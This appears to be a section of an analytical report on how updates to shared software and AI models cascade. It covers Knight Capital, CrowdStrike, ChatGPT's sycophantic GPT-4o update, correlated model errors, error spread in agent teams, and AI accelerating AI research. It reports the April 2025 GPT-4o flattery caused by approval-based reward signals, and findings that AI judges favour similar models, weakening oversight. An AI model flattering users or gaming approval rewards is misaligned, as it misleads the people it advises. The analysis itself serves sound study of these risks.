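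In the refund example, suppose an employee reads every refund that passes the automatic check and spots 80% of the remaining errors. With the old model, 10 wrong refunds in 1,000 pass the check and 2 reach customers. With the new model, 20 pass the check and 4 reach customers if the employee still reads everything. But after a month of the check blocking far fewer refunds, the employee relaxes and reads only half. Now 12 wrong refunds in 1,000 reach customers, six times as many as with the old model, even though the new model makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

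## Three updates that went wrong at scale: Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and ChatGPT

In the refund example, the damage stays within one shop. It spreads much further if the updated system acts thousands of times a second, or if millions of machines get the same update within an hour or so. Ordinary software has failed in both ways, the first at the stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012 and the second at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI twice changed the model behind ChatGPT for a very large number of users at once, then partly or wholly reversed each change.

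### Knight Capital: a new setting and old code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence of events.

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which took each customer's order (the "parent" order) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. Knight stopped using a SMARS function named Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

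Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading programme, and Knight wrote code for it that would replace Power Peg. The programmers reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with this setting would start the new function on a server with the new code, but on a server with the old code it would start Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

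From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody noticed, because Knight did not require a second person to check. Installing the code in stages did not reveal the mistake, presumably because customers' orders did not use the setting until the programme opened on 1 August.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30.

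Seven servers then handled their orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which is about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 a second.

Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the reused setting kept arriving and started Power Peg on those servers too. An old version is a safe fallback only if it still fits the inputs it will receive, so a company that has rewritten its prompts and tools for a new model may not be able to return safely to the old one.

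An automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Staff had to watch a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. If those positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. If the loss also grew evenly, an employee who switched the system off after one minute would have kept it to about $10 million.

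The error also affected investors who had no connection with Knight's software. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

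Dormant code resembles an overhang because both are already in place and need only a trigger. Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop once built a tool for refunding a whole batch of orders after a product recall, and never disconnected it. The old model never used the tool, and the shop has since changed how it stores prices. A new model that finds the tool and uses it would run code that nobody has tested against the current records.

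### CrowdStrike: one file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for attacks from deep inside the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also updated Falcon with small content files that describe new methods of attack, but it sent these to customers without the same stages.

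CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version of the program released in February 2024. One of its definitions listed 21 inputs for the content files to examine, but the program supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st position, so the program never had to look for a 21st input. The first four pieces of content that CrowdStrike released for this feature worked for the same reason.

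On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out content that did specify a value for the 21st position. The company's automatic checker approved the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the program tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

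By then, the file had affected an estimated 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services. Customers who had deliberately stayed a version behind could still be affected, because the file went to every version released since February.

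Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed, and someone generally had to access each of those by hand. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its usual level.

### From crashed computers to cancelled flights

More than half of Delta Air Lines' computer systems ran on Windows, according to Delta. The airline stopped flying while they were down, which left crews and aircraft in the wrong places. During the repair, a crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused, according to *An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian*. Delta had enough crew members but struggled to get a full crew to each flight.

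It was also the busiest travel weekend of the summer, and passengers had booked more than 90% of the seats. If every flight is 90% full, the passengers from one cancelled flight need all the empty seats on nine others of the same size. A few cancellations can therefore fill all the empty seats on a route.

The same faulty file led Delta to cancel about 7,000 flights over five days, while United cancelled nearly 1,500, according to Fortune (2024). Much of Delta's trouble came after the fault was gone. In a filing to investors, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), Delta estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue and had $170 million in extra expenses. Subtracting the $50 million it saved on fuel leaves a loss of $500 million, more than Knight lost.

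### Hospitals

Tully, Rao and colleagues measured the outage's effect on US hospitals by scanning the hospitals' internet addresses, in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). They had already been running these scans every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare 19 July with the two weeks before and after it. They counted a disruption when far fewer of a hospital's addresses than usual responded, or when a connection to its patient records stopped working.

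They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans, reading health records or monitoring a fetus. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to patients or impossible to identify. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

Some of those hospitals would have had a fault on any day, but chance can explain only a small part of the failures in connections to patient records. The researchers recorded 128 of these failures on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day before then. Fifty-two health care organisations with failed connections represented 299 hospitals, so a single fault often affected several hospitals.

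The study cannot show whether patients came to harm. A hospital may have had a backup that was invisible from the internet, and the sample is mainly hospitals that use one brand of records software. The study also misses some indirect effects. Several of the largest laboratory companies had delays or could not process results, so a hospital whose own computers worked might still have waited for test results.

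### The same average, a different worst case

The CrowdStrike outage was caused by a common change, one that reaches many systems at once because they share a supplier or component. If 100 systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, one fails on average, whether or not they share anything. But the chance that many fail on the same day depends almost entirely on what they share.

| Arrangement | Average number of failures | Chance that at least half fail | Chance that all fail |
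|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 1 | Practically zero | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |
| Two suppliers with 50 systems each | 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| One supplier for all 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

If 100 systems each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all fail is 0.01 to the power 100. If they all depend on one component and fail only when it does, the chance is 1%. Dividing them between two independent suppliers makes total failure a hundred times less likely than with one shared component, but makes it about twice as likely that at least half of them fail.

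Systems that share only part of their risk can still all fail together. If half of each system's 1% risk comes from a shared component and half from its own faults, the chance that all 100 fail is about 0.5%, compared with 1% if the whole risk were shared.

The average number of failures is the same in every row, but the average damage may not be. Suppose technicians can repair five systems a day. When the systems fail independently, the technicians nearly always finish within a day, so the expected downtime is about one system-day. When all 100 fail together, repairs take 20 days and the average system is down for 10.5 days. Since there is a 1% chance of this happening, the expected downtime across all 100 systems is 10.5 system-days, about ten times as much. Manual repairs made the CrowdStrike outage worse in this way, because the number of broken machines grew far faster than the number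 of people who could fix them.

The same arithmetic applies to safety checks. If four independent checks each miss 10% of faults, only one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. CrowdStrike had several checks, but its tests all put a wildcard in the 21st position, and its automatic checker treated a missing input as present. Adding another test with the same wildcard would not have caught the fault.

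### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

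An invented example shows how changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.67. Three changes then each reduce the weight of quality by ten percentage points. Any one change leaves it at 70%, and the frank answer still wins, by 0.78 to 0.71. All three together reduce it to 50%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70. The result reverses when the weight falls below 60%, so a team that tested each change separately would not see the reversal.

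OpenAI also tested the combined update before releasing it. The model generally did well on fixed sets of questions covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while a few expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

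The trial was badly suited to finding this problem. Users' thumbs-up ratings were part of the training and also one of the trial's measures. A model trained to win approval tends to do well in a test of approval, just as CrowdStrike's content passed a checker that assumed the wrong number of inputs. A short trial also cannot measure whether flattery leads someone to a bad decision weeks later.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from users' feedback and internal data that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, which removed much of the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. That took about 24 hours, so some people had used the new version for as long as five days. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so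 many users had no reason to suspect that the model advising them had changed.

### GPT-5 and the missing models

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT. It replaced five models for signed-in users, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by 9to5Mac. In OpenAI's tests with web search, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

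Many users were unhappy anyway. Geek News Central's *With GPT-5's Launch, OpenAI Has Removed Older Models* (2025) describes complaints on Reddit that the change had broken users' workflows. Some of the trouble came from GPT-5's launch itself. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* mentions a fault in the switcher, the part of ChatGPT that chose which version of GPT-5 answered.

Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could go back to GPT-4o. The reversal covered only paying users, and GPT-5 remained the default. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

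Business customers had an easier transition. Under OpenAI's guidance, Team plan users kept the older models for 60 days, while large organisations got GPT-5 a week later and their administrators could switch the old models back on. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) reports 5 million paid users of its business products, so these arrangements covered only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

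### Did other companies' applications break?

Docker's *The GPT-5 Launch Broke the AI Internet* (2025) claims that OpenAI shut down older interfaces for developers at the launch and that "a whole lot of apps face-planted overnight". If so, the launch would be the closest parallel in AI to the CrowdStrike update. But the article names no application that failed, and Docker has a commercial interest in its advice to keep a backup model running in the kind of software container it sells.

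Other records contradict the claim. The day after the launch, Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that developers could still use GPT-4o and that OpenAI had announced no plan to withdraw it from them. TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch* also says that companies could still reach older models through the developers' interface. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave notice on 26 September that it would shut down several much older versions of GPT-4, but the first did not shut down until 26 March 2026, more than seven months after GPT-5's launch.

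Developers had lost access to one large model, GPT-4.5-preview, that summer. The forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed* (2025) quotes a notice that OpenAI sent in April, three months before the shutdown. An application that still used the model would have failed in mid-July, over three weeks before GPT-5 arrived.

Applications that named a fixed version therefore had no reason to break on 7 August. The people most exposed had built their routines inside ChatGPT itself, where the old models did disappear. Some companies probably had such routines too, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

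Developers can still choose to use the same model as ChatGPT. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, much like Google's "latest" names, though OpenAI recommends other models for applications in production.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from several suppliers can protect a company from a shared failure only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose the shop uses one supplier's model to prepare refunds and another's to check them, and each is wrong in about 10% of difficult cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of those cases. If half of each model's errors are in cases that mislead both, and the rest are independent, both are wrong in about 5.3%, so more than five times as many mistakes get past the check.

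Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of overlap among more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same supplier or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their suppliers and designs differed.

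*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. It also finds that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. So if the kitchen-appliance shop upgraded both its refund model and its checking model, each could make fewer errors while the checking model caught a smaller share of the refund model's mistakes.

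Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions are easier to compare than long tasks with tools, so the overlap could be quite different for current agents. Even so, the row for two suppliers in the table above is too optimistic for language models, because it assumes that the suppliers' failures are unrelated.

### Faults and improvements

Knight's and CrowdStrike's failures were faults in ordinary software, and the April update to ChatGPT made the model's behaviour worse. GPT-5 was a more capable model, but much of the anger was about the models OpenAI took away. A gain in capability didn't cause the harm in any of these cases. They most resemble such a gain in how the change reaches the systems around it.

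Every computer that ran CrowdStrike's file hit the same error, whereas a new model affects each deployed system differently. Xu and Wu found that a single model replacement made some questions reliably easier and others reliably harder. Replacing a model that many systems share is therefore more likely to help many of them and harm some than to break them all in the same way.

An improvement is also much more likely to reach everyone than a fault is. Suppliers try to prevent the kind of accident that the 1% in the table represents, but they release a more capable model on purpose. Suppose a new model lets each of 40 shops book ten more couriers a day. If all the shops get it on Monday, the courier firm has 400 extra bookings that day. If they switch one by one over 80 days, the firm's workload reaches the same level but grows by an average of only five bookings a day, which gives it time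 to hire drivers.

The shops would not need to share a supplier, because competing models can pass the same threshold within weeks of each other, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did with the 32-step attack.

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on servers the company controlled, so nothing had to be fixed on the devices of its 500 million users. A bad model update is therefore easier to withdraw than CrowdStrike's file was, although withdrawing it does not undo a decision that someone has already made on the model's advice. An improvement may be technically just as easy to withdraw, but people may have less reason to do it. Knight's losses, CrowdStrike's crashes and ChatGPT's flattery gave people an obvious reason to act, while a courier firm's overload would give the 40 shops little reason to go back to a worse model.

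## Experiments with teams of agents: when effects die out and when they spread

The forty shops affect the courier firm only through the number of bookings they make. Agents that work together affect one another more directly, because one agent's output can become part of another's instructions, evidence or stored memory. At the kitchen-appliance shop, the customer agent might tell a stock agent to hold back a batch of kettles. The stock agent might read the customer agent's summaries of complaints to decide which batch is faulty, and both might consult a note about that batch weeks later. If a new model writes the summaries differently, the stock agent's decisions can change even though its own model has not.

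An agent can be influenced by what it reads without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how false claims spread among agents. It counts an agent as having adopted a claim if the agent's conclusion depends on the claim, even if its output never mentions it. Searching the agents' messages for the original wording would miss those cases.

### The branching model

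Whether an effect spreads depends on how many other agents each affected agent affects in turn. If that number is *R* on average, one changed agent affects *R* others, those affect *R*² more, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …. For *R* below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *R*), which is 2 agents when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. When *R* is 1 or more, only the size of the network limits the expected total, though a particular chain can still die out by chance. If *R* is 1.5 and the number of agents that each one affects follows a Poisson distribution, about 42% of chains die out.

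A better model can raise or lower *R*. For an error, *R* is the number of agents that receive it, multiplied by the chance that a recipient misses it and the chance that the recipient then acts on it. Suppose the old model's output goes to three agents, which miss half of the errors and act on 60% of those they miss. *R* is then 0.9, and an error reaches ten agents on average. If a new model misses only 30% of errors, *R* falls to 0.54 and the average number of agents reached falls to about two. But the new model may also call more tools and delegate more work. If its output goes to five agents, *R* returns to 0.9. If that output is also more convincing, so that recipients act on 80% of the errors they miss, *R* rises to 1.2.

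Checks do not stop a useful change, so improvements can spread further than errors. *R* would be 1.8 with the old model's figures if the checks had nothing to filter out.

Xie and colleagues extend the idea to agents that exchange messages over many rounds. In each round, an affected agent passes the claim to each of its readers with probability β and drops the claim with probability δ. They represent the number of readers by the network's spectral radius, ρ, which is *n* if every agent reads *n* others. An agent keeps the claim for 1/δ rounds on average and passes it to about βρ others per round, so *R* is βρ/δ.

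They planted false claims in groups with four different structures and fitted the model to the results. By the end, between 82% and 100% of the agents had adopted the claim. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so an agent that had accepted a claim had at most a 1 in 40 chance of dropping it in each round. In a group of five where everyone reads everyone else, their values for decentralised groups (β = 0.37, δ = 0.025) would give an *R* of about 59. With *R* that high, a model that is somewhat better at correcting itself would make little difference. To stop the spread, it would have to reject the claim when it first reads it. However, a planted claim may be easier or harder to reject than an agent's own mistake, so the fitted values may not apply to ordinary errors.

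*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, describes the wider theory, including network effects, in which a minor change in the agents or their connections can dramatically change how the whole group behaves, and feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other. For example, suppose two shops use pricing agents that react to each other. If each agent changes its price by 80% of the other's last change, a disturbance shrinks to 64% of its size with every round trip and soon dies out. If a new model makes both agents react by 110%, the disturbance grows by 21% with every round trip.

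### Team structure and error amplification

A team's structure determines which agents can catch an error before it becomes part of the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models, six tests and the same total computing budget for each arrangement. In independent teams, the agents never see one another's work, and a final step joins their outputs. In decentralised teams, the agents debate. Centralised teams have an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. Hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with debate between agents.

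| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Amplification in the agents' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The ratio of failed tasks, calculated here from the average success rates, never exceeds 1.2, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3.

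The 17.2 figure isn't evidence of contagion either. Agents in an independent team never read one another's output, so no error can pass between them and *R* is zero. Their errors reached the final answer because no agent checked them. In the three kinds of team that did check, factual errors were 22.7% less common on average than with a single agent, while in independent teams they were 4.6% more common.

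The task mattered more than the team's structure. Centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63% in financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question in parallel. They lowered it from 57% to 28% in a planning game where each step depends on the one before.

Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding more agents tended to make the result worse. A company might sensibly build a team around a model that solves 35% of its tasks alone, then replace the model with one that could solve 60% alone. The team would then score lower than the new model would alone, although it might still score higher than it did with the old model.

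### One new model in a fixed team

Several experiments replace the model behind one agent and leave the others unchanged. *IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in six small teams for programming, mathematics and answering questions. All 20 agents initially ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers replaced each agent's model with five others in turn, without changing any prompts. Of the 100 replacements, 89 raised the team's score, three made no difference and eight lowered it.

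The changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 27.3. The largest gain came on a programming test, when the agent that writes the code was given a stronger model. Giving the same model to the agent that chooses between finished solutions changed nothing. That test had only 33 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. All eight losses came from upgrading agents that choose between or combine candidate answers, and they were small enough to be noise.

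Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models. In a web research test, a centralised team with a weak Claude model as orchestrator and strong Claude models as workers scored 0.42, while a team with strong models in every role scored 0.32. Upgrading only the orchestrator would have lowered the first team's score by 0.10. The test had at most 100 questions, so a difference of that size could be luck. With OpenAI's or Google's models, mixed teams did worse than all-strong teams.

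In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) found that putting a better model in the routing module of an agent system made little difference. Adding examples of corrections to the prompt of the module most responsible for failures made the system worse. They attribute this to later modules having adapted to that module's usual errors.

*TeamTR* (2026) shows mathematically that replacing an agent does not lower the team's guaranteed minimum performance if the new agent's messages stay within a set statistical distance of the old agent's and its estimated value to the team is higher. A model with a sudden new capability would probably exceed that distance, so the guarantee is more likely to apply to small upgrades than to capability jumps.

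### A new model in every role

When a supplier changes a default model, every agent in a team may change at once. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Aligning AI Teams*. They ran the same team of one manager and eight programmers with five Claude models in turn, usually about 30 times for each combination of model and set-up.

In one task, the team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The team had to decide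 which goal to sacrifice. In a second task, recommending news articles, the team had to trade off the number of views against the share of misinformation.

The researchers gave the same tasks to a single agent. The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

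| Model in every role | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

An operator who replaced Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview would have seen the gap almost close in one task and grow by nearly two-thirds in the other. The operator could not have predicted either change by testing the new model as a single agent.

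The gap between a single agent and a team can widen because the single agent improves, so these figures alone do not prove that newer teams missed more patients than older ones. But the Mythos Preview team did perform badly. It caught at most 16% of cases on average without the most effective remedy, which raised its average by 84 percentage points.

Much of the problem in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer had one module to write. Compared with an agent working alone, the team was less likely to run the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that the program was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix this when someone did notice. Averaged over the models, the percentage of cases caught was 24 points higher for the single agent than for the team. After the researchers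 adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was 4 points.

This explanation is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers did not assign the three behaviours at random, and they used a Claude model to identify them in the agents' records. In the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the difference.

Two remedies worked best together. The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any module. This raised the sepsis score by 32 points on average, more than the single agent's advantage of 24. In the news task it recovered 8.5 of 12.4 points. Mutual review, a group chat and telling every programmer it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. In the branching model, an agent that notices an error but leaves it to the others reduces *R* no more than an agent that never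 notices it.

### Agents that work for different people

Srinivasan's agents had the same instructions and the same employer. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), several users compete for a limited resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. The paper compares a coordinator, a single agent acting for everyone, with teams in which each user has a separate agent.

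When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 12% of the best possible result and the coordinator 32%. With the stronger Claude Opus 5, the figures were 30% and 64%. Giving everyone the stronger model more than doubled the team's result, yet the team still did slightly worse than a coordinator running the weaker one. (The Opus 5 averages leave out three of the 25 scenarios because of technical errors.)

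Agents in larger teams also left more of the work to others. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents did something, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead improved the results at every team size.

Messages often reached an agent's context too late to affect what it did. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. In at least 94% of the completed orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent that request or worked for the user who made it, but it had the request in its context when it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while running them again without changes fixed 46%. Letting only a team lead place the order was hardly better than running them again, so a remedy that works for one shared resource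 may fail for another.

Agents can get in one another's way without exchanging messages, because copies of one model with the same evidence tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that all saw the same record. Groups running a Gemini model completed an average of about 5 of 8 jobs. The average was 7.25 when each agent also received a different private number, but only 5.5 when all nine received the same number. Claude Haiku agents made the same choice in every condition, so the numbers did not help them.

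Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on how scarce a shared resource is. Seven very small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Groups of varied models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group did when it could serve fewer than about half of the models, and less often when it could serve more than half.

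The comparison gives the simplest group an advantage. Its results were calculated rather than produced by running models, and the calculation had each member request access with exactly the right probability for the capacity. The other agents did not know the capacity. "Sophistication" here means variety and learning, not a more capable model. Johnson cites a separate test that is closer to an upgrade, in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

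### From simulated teams to deployed systems

Each of these experiments covers only one team or one shared resource. Mao and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues kept the team the same, changed its models, and measured the quality of its final product. They did not count how many other agents behaved differently as a result, or follow the effects into a second organisation. The fear of a cascade depends on *R*, but none of these experiments measured it before and after an upgrade.

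*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) does not supply one either. It describes how trading agents in an electricity grid could copy one another and make prices unstable, and how agents in a welfare system could begin to score people without anyone planning it. The researchers constructed these scenarios to identify possible mechanisms. The scenarios include no frequencies or measured effects, so they do not show how likely such a chain is.

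The simulated teams probably exaggerate some dangers. Their designers gave them conflicting goals or too few resources for everyone, because a task without conflict would reveal little about coordination. No person could intervene, whereas Anthropic's data suggested that people are involved in most real tool calls. Several remedies were also simple. A company could add a safety lead or a check for unread messages in an afternoon.

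In other respects the simulations are milder than real deployments. Most of the teams had fewer than 20 agents and worked on one task at a time, while deployed agents may keep notes for months and send their output to other companies. Cost is part of the reason. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through 74 of their scenarios with a team running Opus 5 uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

The specific percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over to deployed systems. The more useful finding is that a stronger model can widen a team's safety gap in one task and narrow it in another, so operators have a reason to test the whole team after an upgrade.

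Estimating *R* would take far more data than one nine-agent team can provide. If the number of agents that each agent affects follows a Poisson distribution, distinguishing an *R* of 0.9 from an *R* of 1 with reasonable confidence requires following the effects of about 360 affected agents. A courier firm or a large software company may already have enough records of agents' messages and actions to try this.

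## New models inside the laboratories that build them

A new model can also affect the laboratory that built it. An AI laboratory is a deployed system like the kitchen-appliance shop, but its product is the next model. If a better model helps the staff build its successor sooner, that successor can help with the one after it. At the extreme, a model would design and build its own successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company had not reached this point.

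### How a new model enters the research process

Building a model takes engineers, who write code, maintain computing clusters and supervise training runs, and researchers, who choose experiments and interpret the results. Anthropic's staff once did all of this themselves. From about 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. By mid-2026 the agents were running code and passing hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from less than 10% before February 2025.

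A new model can start on this work before anyone outside the laboratory has heard of it, because the code, tests, clusters and agents are already in place. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, reports that code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times the level before coding agents in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He links the first-quarter jump to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not announce until 7 April.

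A model mostly speeds up work on its successors, so its effect on progress is delayed. The system card for Mythos Preview cited this delay as reassurance. If AI had helped to produce the model's high scores, the help had come from earlier models, so it was not evidence that Mythos Preview itself was speeding up research to a worrying degree. Ryan Greenblatt rejects that reasoning in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He argues that if weaker models already speed up the work a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend, but it came out too soon after Mythos Preview to settle the matter.

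### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More code does not prove that the models are improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's search for more direct evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

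The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

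This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's general index, on which public models were still close to the old trend in early autumn. The results differ partly because METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the scores of the public models alone. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend.

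The speedup fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR's baseline was already a period of fast progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to appear. If the two indices are comparable, progress at twice METR's baseline pace is nearly four times as fast as in the two years before the baseline period.

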